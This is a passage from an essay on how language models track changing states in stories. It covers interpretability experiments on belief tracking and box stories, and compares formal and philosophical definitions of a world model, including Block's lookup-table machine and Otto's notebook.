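The box experiments found that the model passes along an object's position in the story and fetches its name later. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe the same kind of operation in more detail in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and asked what one character believes a container holds. The model answered 95.7% of these questions correctly, and 99% when the story stated who could see whom.

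As the model processes the story, it labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla, the cup and the drink together. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the final token. Attention matches them with the labels stored at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink". Another round of attention uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each round a lookback. One copy of the label is stored with the information and serves as its address, and another copy at the question serves as a pointer to it.

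One experiment tested this account by copying activations from a second story, where the answer was "tea" and came first, into a run on the original story, where the answer was "coffee" and came second. If the copied activations hold only the label, the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the original story, which was the answer to neither question. That result would be strange if the account were wrong. The model did answer "beer" almost every time when the activations came from layers between 34 and 52. When they came from beyond layer 56, it answered "tea", because by then the word had replaced the label. The experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model had answered correctly before the intervention.

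No event in the basic stories changes the result of an earlier one, so the stories test how a model retrieves a stored link, not how it combines changes. Other versions state who can see whom, which requires the model to infer beliefs. If Bob can watch Carla, the model has to conclude that he believes the cup contains coffee, though no sentence mentions this belief. Prakash and colleagues found a separate lookback that uses the sentence about visibility to retrieve what the observed character did.

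Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied stories in which a character's belief differs from reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In several Qwen2.5 models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, they found a small set of directions in the activations whose replacement changes the colour in the answer. They call this set the value slot. Directions identified using questions about Anna's belief controlled the answers to questions about reality almost as well, with 87% to 95% of the full effect. The slot therefore holds a colour but does not determine whether the colour is Anna's belief or the truth.

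The model chooses between the real colour and the believed colour at the question. Steele and colleagues took a small component of the activations, which they call a router, from the end of a question about someone's belief in another context, with a different object and colour. They inserted it at the end of a question that the model would otherwise answer with the real colour. The answer switched from red, the real colour, to blue, the colour Anna believed the object to be, and never to the colour from the other context. Deleting the belief router from an otherwise normal run of OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and deleting the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%.

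When the reader of a story has to infer Anna's belief from what she saw, the same slot carries the inferred colour. Swapping which painter she watched changed the answer in about 99% of cases. When the story stated her belief, adding a sentence about what she could see hardly ever changed it.

A probe could still distinguish, from the colour words alone, the colour in the clause about Anna from the colour in the clause about reality, and it did so perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model thus has this distinction early, just as CodeLlama-13B has the number of the box that the jar left, but the slot that controls the answer doesn't contain it. These experiments used small models (7 to 14 billion weights) and sentences from a few templates, and one secondary check of the router method failed on the Qwen models.

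### Why the tasks push models different ways

One reason for the difference is how often each task requires the state. The reshuffling networks had to output it after every instruction, and the Othello network needed much of it after every move, but the box models were asked a question only at the end. These results show that ordinary text seldom rewards a transformer for writing out a full state early, not that a transformer can't do so.

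The structure of the changes also matters. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* grades tasks by how far the changes depend on one another. In the lowest grade, facts never change after the text states them, as in stories where nobody moves anything. In the second, changes are "by value", meaning that an instruction supplies the new value. In the top two grades, variables affect each other, to a limited extent in the third and without restriction in the fourth. An instruction to put the watch into Box 1 is a change by value, so a network can wait to process it until someone asks about Box 1. Reshuffling five objects belongs in the top grade, and a network that waited until the end would have to do all the work in a limited number of layers. Running Tang's probes on stories with sentences like "Move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1", which Tang's stories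 do not include, would be a good test of this explanation.

The limited evidence from larger models mostly agrees with the box experiments. Prakash and colleagues found that parts of their account also hold for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mamidanna and colleagues in which models solved multi-step arithmetic at the last token without computing intermediate answers along the way.

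*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) told models that three people standing in a line had swapped places up to ten times, then asked which side of one person another was on. GPT-4o was right in at least 96% of cases at every number of swaps, without writing out any steps. Llama3-70B was right in 82% of cases after one swap and was near chance from two swaps onwards. Three people have only six possible orders, which a transformer can track in a fixed number of layers, so GPT-4o's accuracy is equally consistent with keeping track of the order while reading and with rebuilding it when asked.

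When asked to write out its reasoning, Llama3-70B scored between 72% and 90% after one to ten swaps. A model that writes down the order after each swap maintains the state in its own text, whatever its activations contain. Many current systems write out long reasoning before they answer, so the whole system may handle a story differently than the model does in one pass.

| Task | Model | What it keeps | What it computes at the question | Evidence |
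|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box stories (Tang and colleagues) | CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B | Links between objects and boxes; remove tags on objects | The contents of the queried box | Linear probes, interventions, three failure tests |
| Reshuffled objects (Li and colleagues) | Small GPT-2 and Pythia models trained on the task | Merged stretches of reshuffles; the full order at every token | Nothing further, since each token requires the order | Probes, interventions, error patterns |
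| Othello (Rofin and colleagues) | Small transformer trained on random games | The board after each move, less accurately for squares that do not affect the next one | The legal moves, at every token | Linear probes, analysis of the training signal |
| Who believes what is in a cup (Prakash and colleagues) | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Order labels for character, container and drink, stored together | Which drink matches, then its name | Interventions |
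| Belief against reality (Steele and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B | Both colours | Whether to answer with the belief or the truth | Interventions, deletion of components |
| Swaps among three people (Rezaee and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Llama3-70B | Unknown | Unknown | Answers only |

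## Definitions of a world model, tested on a network that rebuilds state

Two researchers can agree about everything the rebuilding network stores and computes and still disagree about whether it has a world model, because they mean different things by the phrase. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no generally accepted definition. People apply the label to video generators that do not model actions, and to language models whose activations may or may not encode causes and effects. The three imaginary box networks are good test cases for a definition because we know exactly what each one stores.

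### A model as something readable inside the network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model by what a simple function can read from a network's activations. Kenneth Li had earlier helped to find the board in the Othello network's activations, and the definition generalises results of that sort. It has these parts:

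| Part | Meaning | In the box story |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | The world | What happens to the boxes, and which question someone asks |
| $\alpha$ | Observation, which turns the world into input | Writing the story and the question |
| $X$ | Input | The text |
| $Z$ | An internal space | Activations that the researcher chooses to examine |
| $Y$ | Output | Scores for the next word |
| $M$ | The model, a simplified picture of the world | Which object is in which box |
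| $g$ | A simple function from $Z$ to $M$ | A probe |
| $\varphi_1$ | A simple function from $W$ to $M$ | Opening the boxes and listing what is in them |

The network computes a function from $X$ to $Y$. The researcher cuts it in two at $Z$, so that $f_1$ goes from the input to the activations and $f_2$ from the activations to the output. Then $Z$ contains the world model $M$ if

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

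The equation compares two ways of listing what the boxes contain. One is to open them and look. The other is to write the story down, run the first part of the network on it and apply $g$ to the activations. If the two lists agree whatever happened to the boxes, $Z$ contains a model of them. Real networks make mistakes, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation, but they don't specify how good it has to be.

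Both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ have to be simple. A complicated $g$ could track the objects itself from traces of the words, and its success would then be evidence about the text instead of the network. Researchers therefore often restrict $g$ to linear functions, which take a fixed weighted sum of the activations. Without a limit on $\varphi_1$, we could pick any $g$ and call whatever it computes the model. When nobody can describe the world mathematically, the paper suggests limiting $\varphi_1$ to things a person could understand, such as judging whether a reviewer liked a product.

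The definition covers only the state of the world at a given time, so a network can satisfy it without being able to predict the effects of any action.

### Learned, emergent, causal and local

A network can meet this condition for uninteresting reasons, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. They call a world model learned if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input, meaning no simple $h$ from $X$ to $M$ satisfies $h = g \circ f_1$. For example, linear probes can recover the locations of cities from a language model's activations, but counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of such facts. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), fixed word associations reproduced most of the probes' success at recovering places and dates once the baseline had the correct referent. Language models still did better than the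 baseline, and the paper does not conclude that they lack world models. This problem affects the box story less, because associations with the word "apple" don't reveal which box the apple is in this time.

The emergent condition does the same job for the output. A world model is emergent if no simple $h$ from $Y$ to $M$ satisfies $h \circ f_2 = g$. If researchers train a network to rate the mood of a text, it is hardly news that its activations represent mood. (The word often means something else in this field, namely an ability that appears suddenly during training.)

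A causal world model has to affect the output. Let $A$ be some aspect of the output, and let $h$ now be the function that picks it out. The model is causal if some function $\varphi_2$ from $M$ to $A$ satisfies

$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

The paper's example comes from Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when they fixed this neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron controlled the tone but did not determine the next character. The model would be causally complete if $M$ determined the whole output.

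This equation holding on ordinary texts is weak evidence, because a network that ignores its table but gets the right answers some other way will still match the table. The equation also has to hold for activations that no text would produce, so the test needs interventions.

Finally, a local world model satisfies these equations only for some worlds, a subset $W'$ of $W$. A general-purpose language model might represent the state of a box story but not of a chess game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local world models are the most anyone will find in such systems. They use "local" differently from Tang and colleagues, who probed for local state, meaning the state of the one box in question. A network that keeps a table of all seven boxes, but only in stories worded like its training examples, has a local world model of the global state. A network that can rebuild the contents of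 a single box in any story has a non-local world model of local state.

### Where to look in the rebuilding network

In a transformer, the researcher must choose $Z$ so that everything that affects the output passes through it. An appendix to the paper explains that in a middle layer $Z$ has to include the vectors at every token, because later heads can still read any of them. The vector at the last token is enough only at the last layer. A probe that reads one token's vector in a middle layer still fits the definition, because $g$ may ignore the other vectors.

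Suppose the question has just named Box 1, and $g$ reads only the last token. If $M$ is the contents of every box, the rebuilding network has no world model at that token, because it never computes what Boxes 0 and 2 contain. The keeping network may not have one there either, because its latest table is at the last full stop, and a probe at the last token will find the table only if the network has copied it forward. (A recurrent keeping network carries its table in the hidden state, so it always has a world model at the last token.) If $M$ is only the contents of the box asked about, both networks have a world model at the last token once they have gathered the answer.

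Now let $g$ read every token in a layer where the records are complete. The keeping network passes easily, because $g$ can read the latest table. More surprisingly, the rebuilding network can pass too, even with $M$ as the contents of every box. Write the opening arrangement as a grid with a row for each box and a column for each object, with a 1 wherever an object is and 0 elsewhere. Write each update record as a grid of changes, $\Delta_t$. "Put the watch into Box 1" adds 1 to the watch's entry for Box 1. "Remove the jar from Box 2" subtracts 1 from the jar's entry for Box 2. "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1" does one of each. Then

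$$s_T = s_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T$$

In the example, the row for Box 1 ends up with a 1 for the peach, the watch and the apple, and the other two rows contain only zeros, which is correct. Addition is linear, so it is allowed in $g$.

This world model is also learned, because no linear function of the separate words could compute it. Such a function adds a fixed amount for each word. "Put" and "Remove" would have to contribute different amounts in a sentence about the jar, to record whether the jar came or went, but the same amount in a sentence about the watch, because that sentence doesn't affect the jar. The model is emergent, since an answer about Box 1 does not reveal the contents of the other boxes. It is causal if the later layers work from these records, because changing "watch" to "book" in a record then changes both the sum and the answer.

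So with this choice of $Z$ and $M$, the rebuilding network has a model of all the boxes before anyone asks about any of them, although only the researcher's probe does the addition. A transformer could do the addition with very little computation. Because attention sums values, a single head that attended equally to the opening description and every record could write out the whole table, up to a constant factor. This weakens the objection that a network doesn't have what only a probe computes.

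The result depends on how the story is worded. If the last sentence is "Move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1", its grid of changes depends on what Box 0 holds at that point. The record has to be something like a rule, and applying a rule to a state means multiplying, which a linear $g$ can't do. A more powerful $g$ could, but then we would again be unsure whether the network or the probe was tracking the boxes. A network that handles both wordings therefore has a readable model of all the boxes for only one of them.

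The failure of Tang and colleagues' global probes on real models is therefore evidence against a table at any of the tokens they tried, but not against a set of records that together make up a table.

### Reading the answer from the output

The contents of Box 1, gathered at the last token, are a world model that the rebuilding network certainly has. They would fail the emergence condition if Box 1 held only the peach, because the scores for the next word would then put "peach" far ahead of every other noun, and a simple $h$ could read the contents of the box from those scores.

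With three objects in the box, the result depends on how the network lists them. If any of the three could come first, the network should give all of them high scores, and $h$ can read off the full contents. If the network has learned to name objects in the order they appear in the story, "peach" takes nearly all the probability, and the next-word scores may contain no information about the watch and the apple. The contents would then count as emergent, but only because $Y$ stops after one word, while the complete written answer names all three objects.

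The answer can fail this condition and still be a world model, but finding it in the network is then uninteresting, because any network that answers correctly must contain the answer somewhere by the end. The order of the objects in the reshuffling networks is likewise not emergent, because training required the networks to output it after every instruction. The Othello network is a better example, because it outputs legal moves rather than the board, and different boards can allow the same moves.

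This leaves the update records as the more interesting candidate for a world model in the rebuilding network. Together they are a model of every box, but only as long as a simple function can combine them.

### Why the table network nearly passes

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it finds the next board by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but their main equation does not exclude such a program. Suppose the table network has one unit for each possible story, active only for that story. With three boxes, four objects and twelve operations, it needs about 8.9 trillion units. A linear $g$ can give each unit twelve weights, one for each pairing of an object with a box, that record how its story ends. It then reads the contents of every box correctly. No simple function could read those contents from the text or from one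 answer, and switching on a different unit changes the answer to match that unit's story.

But this $g$ has about 107 trillion weights, and all its information about boxes is in those weights. It would also be useless on any story left out of its training, because that story's unit would never have been active. When $X$ and $Z$ differ greatly in size, the paper recommends replacing $f_1$ with a random function from $X$ to $Z$ and checking whether some other simple function can still recover $M$. Here one can, because $Z$ is so large that every story gets its own random vector, and $g$ can again attach the right arrangement to each. The table network therefore does no better than random wiring on this check. The records in the rebuilding network should pass it, because a linear function would not be able to recover the contents of the boxes in trillions of different stories from a few thousand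 random numbers per token.

### Judging a network by its output alone

On a behavioural definition, none of this matters. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a game or the box story with its 256 arrangements. Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of all continuations that the rules allow from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the set of continuations to which the network gives a non-negligible probability after the sequence $s$. The network recovers the world if, for every state $q$ and every sequence $s$ that leads to it,

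$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

A network that predicts every next token exactly satisfies this definition, but one that is nearly right can still be very far from satisfying it. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect-4 in which players keep dropping discs until all seven columns are full. A program that always gives each column the same probability uses no information about the board, but on a board with 1,000 rows it proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because very few states have a full column.

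Their remedy uses the Myhill-Nerode theorem from formal language theory, which implies that any two different states differ in some allowed continuation, though the shortest such continuation may be many steps long. This gives two tests. For compression, the researchers take two sequences that lead to the same state and check whether the network allows the same continuations after both. For distinction, they take sequences that lead to different states and check whether the network allows the continuations that distinguish those states.

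"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" reports tests on transformers trained on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with some noise in the distances, and one on random walks. Almost every turn they proposed was legal, and a probe found the current intersection in over 90% of cases. A compression test measured how often the networks treated two routes to the same place alike. A perfect map scores 1, but the networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, respectively. On finding the continuations that separate different places, they scored 0.20, 0.24 and 1.00.

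Detours showed the difference in practice. The network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of trips without detours. This fell to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still gave valid directions for 74% of trips when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with random legal ones. Results were similar in Othello, where a network trained on invented games did well on both tests and one trained on championship games did poorly.

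Follow-up work suggests that some of this incoherence came from the particular networks and data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with 48-layer networks of 88 million weights. Extra depth improved results substantially, while extra width barely helped. The paper tested only routes of up to 50 steps, where the original went up to 100, so the scores aren't directly comparable. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) compared behavioural scores for navigation networks with measurements of their activations. Smaller networks had better behavioural scores, but a large one trained on random walks did about as well on the internal measures and better on the causal one. Ranking networks by behaviour can therefore give a different order from ranking them by what they represent. Training on random walks improved internal representations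 in every design tested.

The keeping, rebuilding and table networks get perfect scores on both of Vafa's tests, because we assumed that they answer every question correctly. This is why Li, Viégas and Wattenberg object to behavioural definitions. Someone who cares only whether a network is reliable might see no problem, since a perfect score covers every allowed continuation, including any detour.

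The compression test is more revealing for real networks, which make mistakes. The story with two pills, in which an instruction removes the one in Box 0, ends in the same state as a story in which only Box 3 ever held a pill. After the removal, though, CodeLlama-13B often omitted the pill from Box 3 as well. We would expect this sort of error from a network that answers from records of changes, because it can treat two histories differently even when they lead to the same state.

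Researchers can also apply the idea to activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the sets of neurons, $N$ and $N'$, that are active after two sequences, and measures compression as the share that they have in common:

$$\frac{|N \cap N'|}{|N \cup N'|}$$

For sequences that lead to different states, it measures distinction by subtracting this share from 1. The keeping and rebuilding networks differ on this version. If two stories reach the same arrangement by different moves, the keeping network's latest tables are identical, but the rebuilding network's records differ until it combines them to answer a question.

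### Maps, orreries and simulators

Andreas (2024), in the recorded talk *Language Models as World Models*, treats being a model as a matter of degree. A map of the solar system shows how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury, but not where either planet will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, can also show when the planets will next line up. It can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, because the maker built their orbits into it. That requires a simulator that calculates the forces between the bodies. Andreas ranks models by the questions people can answer with them and by how much work they leave to the user. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes the same scale, from a blog post by Andreas, and puts a look-up table at the bottom.

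The table network belongs there. The keeping network redraws its map after every sentence, so it is like an orrery, with each new sentence turning the crank. Mitchell likewise compares a language model's ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery.

The rebuilding network is harder to classify because its records require more computation but can be used to answer more questions. Suppose someone asks where the jar would be if nobody had removed it. A network with the records could skip the removal and correctly answer Box 2. The keeping network's latest table shows only that Box 2 is empty, so that network would have to go back to an earlier table and redo every later change. The imaginary rebuilding network has no circuit for skipping a record, but it has the starting conditions and the list of events, which are what a simulator needs.

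How much work the rebuilding network leaves to its user depends on who the user is. The later layers have a good deal of work to do if they use the set of records as the model, while a person who uses the whole network as the model has almost none. Mitchell points out that nobody understands well what acts as the user of a model inside a brain or a machine. The choice of $Z$ raises the same problem in a more precise form.

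Andreas's remarks about real models also fit the rebuilding network. An audience member asked how he knew that a probe had found a particular state and not something that tends to occur with it. Andreas raised the deeper question of whether the model just collects everything the text has said about each object, and the probe reads that collection. He thought this was probably true, but pointed out that these representations still have structure and affect what the model writes.

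### Models that someone can run forward

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to act in an environment, a world model usually predicts what an action would lead to. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls such a model explicit if the system has learned a transition function, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, that it can query directly to simulate future states. An implicit world model has no separate transition function, but its predictions reflect how the world changes. "Explicit" here describes the rule for changing the state, whereas Dennett and Kirsh used the word for information about the state itself.

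The keeping network comes close to having an explicit world model, because at each sentence it takes a table and a change and produces the next table. An experimenter could insert an invented table into its activations, supply a sentence and read off the result, though this step need not happen in a separate part of the network. The rebuilding network has no step that turns one complete arrangement into the next, so its world model is at most implicit. Its user can still run a story forward by adding a sentence and asking about each box. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) grades systems by such abilities, from Predictors to Simulators to Evolvers, which revise their own models when predictions fail. It leaves open what form a world model should take.

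The table below gives the verdicts on the three networks. For the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, it assumes that $g$ is linear.

| Definition | Keeping network | Rebuilding network | Table network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg: every box, read from all tokens in a middle layer | Yes | Yes if each sentence names the objects it moves, otherwise no | Satisfies the equation but fails the check with random wiring |
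| The same, read from the last token only | Only if it copies its table there | No | The same |
| The same, but only the box asked about, read from the last token after the question | Yes, but not emergent | Yes, but not emergent | Yes, but not emergent |
| Vafa and colleagues: the right continuations after every sequence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Andreas: which questions, and how much work | A map that each sentence updates | Records that could answer more questions with more work | A look-up table |
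| Oh: an explicit transition function | Nearly | No | No |

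## Is rebuilding as good as keeping? The arguments on both sides

The formal definitions of a world model disagree about the rebuilding network, largely because they examine different parts of it. A more general argument for treating the two methods alike does not depend on where anyone looks:

1. A system has a model of a situation if something in the system plays the role of one, by guiding its predictions and actions as the facts of the situation require.
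2. In a network that reliably rebuilds state, the update records and the circuits that combine them play this role.
3. So a network that reliably rebuilds state has a model of the situation.

This parity argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its premises. The premise about reliability is partly empirical and will be true of only some networks, while the premise about roles is philosophical.

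Even if the conclusion is right and the rebuilding network has a model of the boxes, it doesn't follow that the network represents the contents of Box 1 before anyone asks. Similarly, someone can know a city well without ever having worked out the quickest way from the museum to the station.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known defence of the idea that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers think Otto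 also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

A critic could say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about where the museum is when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step to explanations of nearly everything Otto does, as if we explained Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory.

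Clark and Chalmers do not claim that people believe everything they could look up. They treat Otto's notebook entries as clear cases of belief because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, automatically trusts what he finds, and wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it. They are unsure whether belief requires the last of these features.

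The text in a language model's context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time, meets some of these conditions better than the notebook does. Otto cannot read his notebook in the shower or in the dark, whereas a transformer's attention heads can draw on the earlier text every time the model predicts a word. The trust condition is less straightforward. In a box story, the model has to rely on the text because it has no other information about the apple. But a claim in the text can also compete with what the model learned in training, as the false claim about the capital of France did in Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' experiment. A sensible person weighs a newspaper's claims against what they already know in much this way, but Otto does not read his notebook like that. The text usually doesn't meet the condition of past acceptance, because a user wrote it, though notes that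 the model writes for itself while reasoning come closer.

The rebuilding network has the most trouble with the requirement of easy access. Otto's notebook contains the address itself. Suppose he kept a diary of changes instead, with entries such as "museum on 53rd Street", "museum moving to 51st Street" and "move cancelled". He would then have to work out the address from the entries, which he could manage with three but would often get wrong with three hundred. Clark and Chalmers discuss Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. They say she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street, but they would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle for the answer and got mixed results. By that standard, a rebuilding network could believe the answers in short stories, but the case for saying so would weaken as the stories grew longer.

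But Lucy retrieves something her memory already contains, while the diary keeper has to derive something his diary never states. Otto's case is good evidence that beliefs need not be inside the head, but it does not show that an answer nobody has yet worked out can be a belief. Someone could therefore agree with Clark and Chalmers about Otto and with Audi that the rebuilding network has only a disposition to believe. A defender of parity can still appeal to the idea that roles matter, but has to argue separately that a short derivation makes no more difference than a slow connection.

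### People who work things out when asked

If a network that works out a fact on demand doesn't count as representing it, many human beliefs may not count either. When someone asks where your car is, you may have to reason that you drove it to the station this morning and your sister collected it at noon, so it must be at her house. Most people would say afterwards that they knew where the car was.

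The psychologist Norbert Schwarz has argued that people often construct their attitudes when asked about them. On his account, a person asked how satisfied she is with her life forms a judgement from whatever comes to mind, which would explain why an earlier survey question can change her answer. The parallel with networks is imperfect, because there may be no settled fact about her satisfaction for her answer to match, whereas the box story determines where the apple is.

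*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about cases where there is a fact to get right. People plan and predict by imagining what will happen, but a cluttered scene contains more detail than working memory can hold. On one theory, they simplify the scene first and then simulate it. Chen and colleagues see a paradox in this, because finding the best simplification would require simulating the whole scene, which is more work than including everything.

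In their alternative model, people build the simplified scene during the simulation. To predict where a falling ball will land, a person starts by representing only the ball and the floor. She imagines the ball moving a little way, looks at that part of the picture, and adds any obstacle she finds there. Obstacles that have not mattered for a while tend to drop out of memory, and the picture stores everything she is not representing.

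Chen and colleagues compared this model with a rival on which people represent the objects that make the most difference to the result. They first reanalysed experiments by Ho and colleagues in which people planned a route through a maze. In two of these, participants had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it. The share of participants who uncovered each obstacle correlated with the new model's predictions at 0.88 and 0.95, and with the rival's at 0.65 and 0.74.

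Their own experiments used the falling ball and tested people's memory for the obstacles afterwards. Some obstacles were chosen to separate the two theories. The ball would hit some of these without changing which of five buckets it landed in. Others had a large effect on where it landed, but the ball hit them in only about half of the simulated runs. The rival theory predicted that people would remember the obstacles that affected the result. Instead, people remembered the ones the ball was more likely to hit, as the new model predicted. The new model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and the rival's at −0.65.

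People seem to represent an object when their simulation reaches it and to leave out much of the rest. It would be odd to conclude that they have no model of the scene, so this is good evidence that having a model doesn't require representing everything at once.

The evidence about rebuilding is weaker. The obstacles stayed in view and never moved, so one glance gave an obstacle's current position, whereas a transformer looking back at a box story gets a history of changes. On this account, people also have a simulator that produces the next state from the current one, which the imaginary rebuilding network lacks. The method also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues note that in both tasks objects affect each other only when close together, so a person knows where to look next.

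An opponent of parity could accept the comparison with people and conclude that we have fewer beliefs than we suppose. Audi already says this about many things people have never considered. The position is consistent, but "belief" would then cover much less of what we rely on to explain what people do.

### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that producing the right responses is not enough for intelligence. Block imagined a list of every conversation of up to an hour in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is finite, because people can type only so much in an hour, and programmers write it in advance. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It can keep up any conversation for an hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence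 it shows is its programmers'.

The table network is a small version of Block's machine. If playing the role of a model means only giving the right answers, the table network has a world model too, a conclusion few people would accept. A defender of parity therefore has to expand the premise about roles to cover how the network gets its answers.

That addition need not exclude the rebuilding network. Block complains that his machine echoes other people's thinking, like a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The rebuilding network works out the contents of Box 1 itself by combining the records, even in stories that nobody has told before. Each extra sentence adds one record for the network, but multiplies the size of the table by twelve in the example with twelve possible operations. Block puts the number of strings for his machine at $10^{1500}$.

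Size is better treated as evidence of the difference than as its definition. Block considers the proposal that intelligent systems must avoid explosive growth in size, and replies that it is ambiguous. If a system only has to put off that growth until the conversation is over, a large enough table could count as intelligent. If it has to avoid the growth altogether, people might fail the test, because human thinking may succeed only on short enough problems.

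Block also gives some support to parity. He did not want his argument to imply that creatures must think as humans do, so he imagined Martians who behave like us but whose minds work differently. For example, a machine that draws conclusions from English sentences could apply complicated rules directly to the sentences, or it could first translate each sentence into a more logical language, which takes some effort but allows simpler rules. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to use differences like this as grounds for denying that the Martians are intelligent. The choice between keeping and rebuilding is similar, because it is largely a choice about when to do the work.

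Block does not say what kind of processing intelligence requires, beyond calling it rich. An opponent could suggest that it includes an up-to-date description of the world, but would need a reason that Block's machine does not provide. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes his diagnosis, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

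Researchers can test whether a real network relies on a table by withholding some cases from its training. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), cite two such tests. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and a network that trained on games with only three of them did equally well on games that began with the fourth. Another network was trained on a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. At first it memorised the answers, so it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Later it learned a general method, handled new examples well, and lost the parts that stored the memorised answers.

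Passing this kind of test does not show that a network uses a few simple rules. Other research suggests that the Othello network chooses moves with thousands of narrow rules, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this may make its behaviour less like that of a mind. Many cases fall between a lookup table and a tidy procedure for rebuilding state, and the parity argument becomes less convincing as a network gets closer to a table.

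### Does each belief need its own state?

Another objection comes from *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), in which William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that everyday explanations treat beliefs as discrete states with their own effects. On this view, a person can lose one belief and keep the others, and one belief can cause an action while another that would have led to the same action plays no part. The paper describes a small network that learned to classify sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It stored all sixteen in the same weights, so no separate part stored the fact about dogs, and asking which stored fact caused a particular answer seemed to make no sense. If human memory works like this, the paper concludes, there are no beliefs of the kind that everyday explanations assume.

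In the rebuilding network, each update record is a discrete state with its own effects. If an experimenter deleted the record of the watch going into Box 1, the network would answer "the peach and the apple", and its answers about the other boxes would not change. Until a question names Box 1, the network has separate states only for the events, and it then forms a separate state for the box's whole contents.

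Keeping the world state does not guarantee a discrete state for each fact. A recurrent network that holds its whole table in one vector could mix the entries so thoroughly that nobody could change the apple's location without disturbing the peach's. Having discrete states is therefore largely independent of keeping the world state. This weakens the objection an opponent of parity could make, that rebuilding is decisively different from keeping because it does not guarantee discrete states.

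For real models, the more pressing problem is what the discrete states mean. The remove tags in CodeLlama-13B have clear effects of their own, but because they don't specify the box, they are poor candidates for the belief that the jar has left Box 2. Anyone who agrees with Schwitzgebel that a belief is a pattern of dispositions can also reject the demand for a separate state.

### Seven answers about one apple

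The objection from coherence is about whether answers to different questions could all be true together. Suppose a story has seven boxes, and a network answers a question about any one of them correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that all seven answers are correct is

$$0.9^7 \approx 0.478$$

A network that is right nine times in ten about each box therefore gets the whole arrangement right less than half the time. Worse, its answers may not describe any possible arrangement. For simplicity, suppose every error either leaves the apple out of its box or puts it in a wrong one. The network then reports the apple in no box with probability $0.1 \times 0.9^6 \approx 0.053$, and only in one wrong box with probability $6 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.035$. In the remaining wrong cases, 43% of all stories, it reports the apple in two or more boxes.

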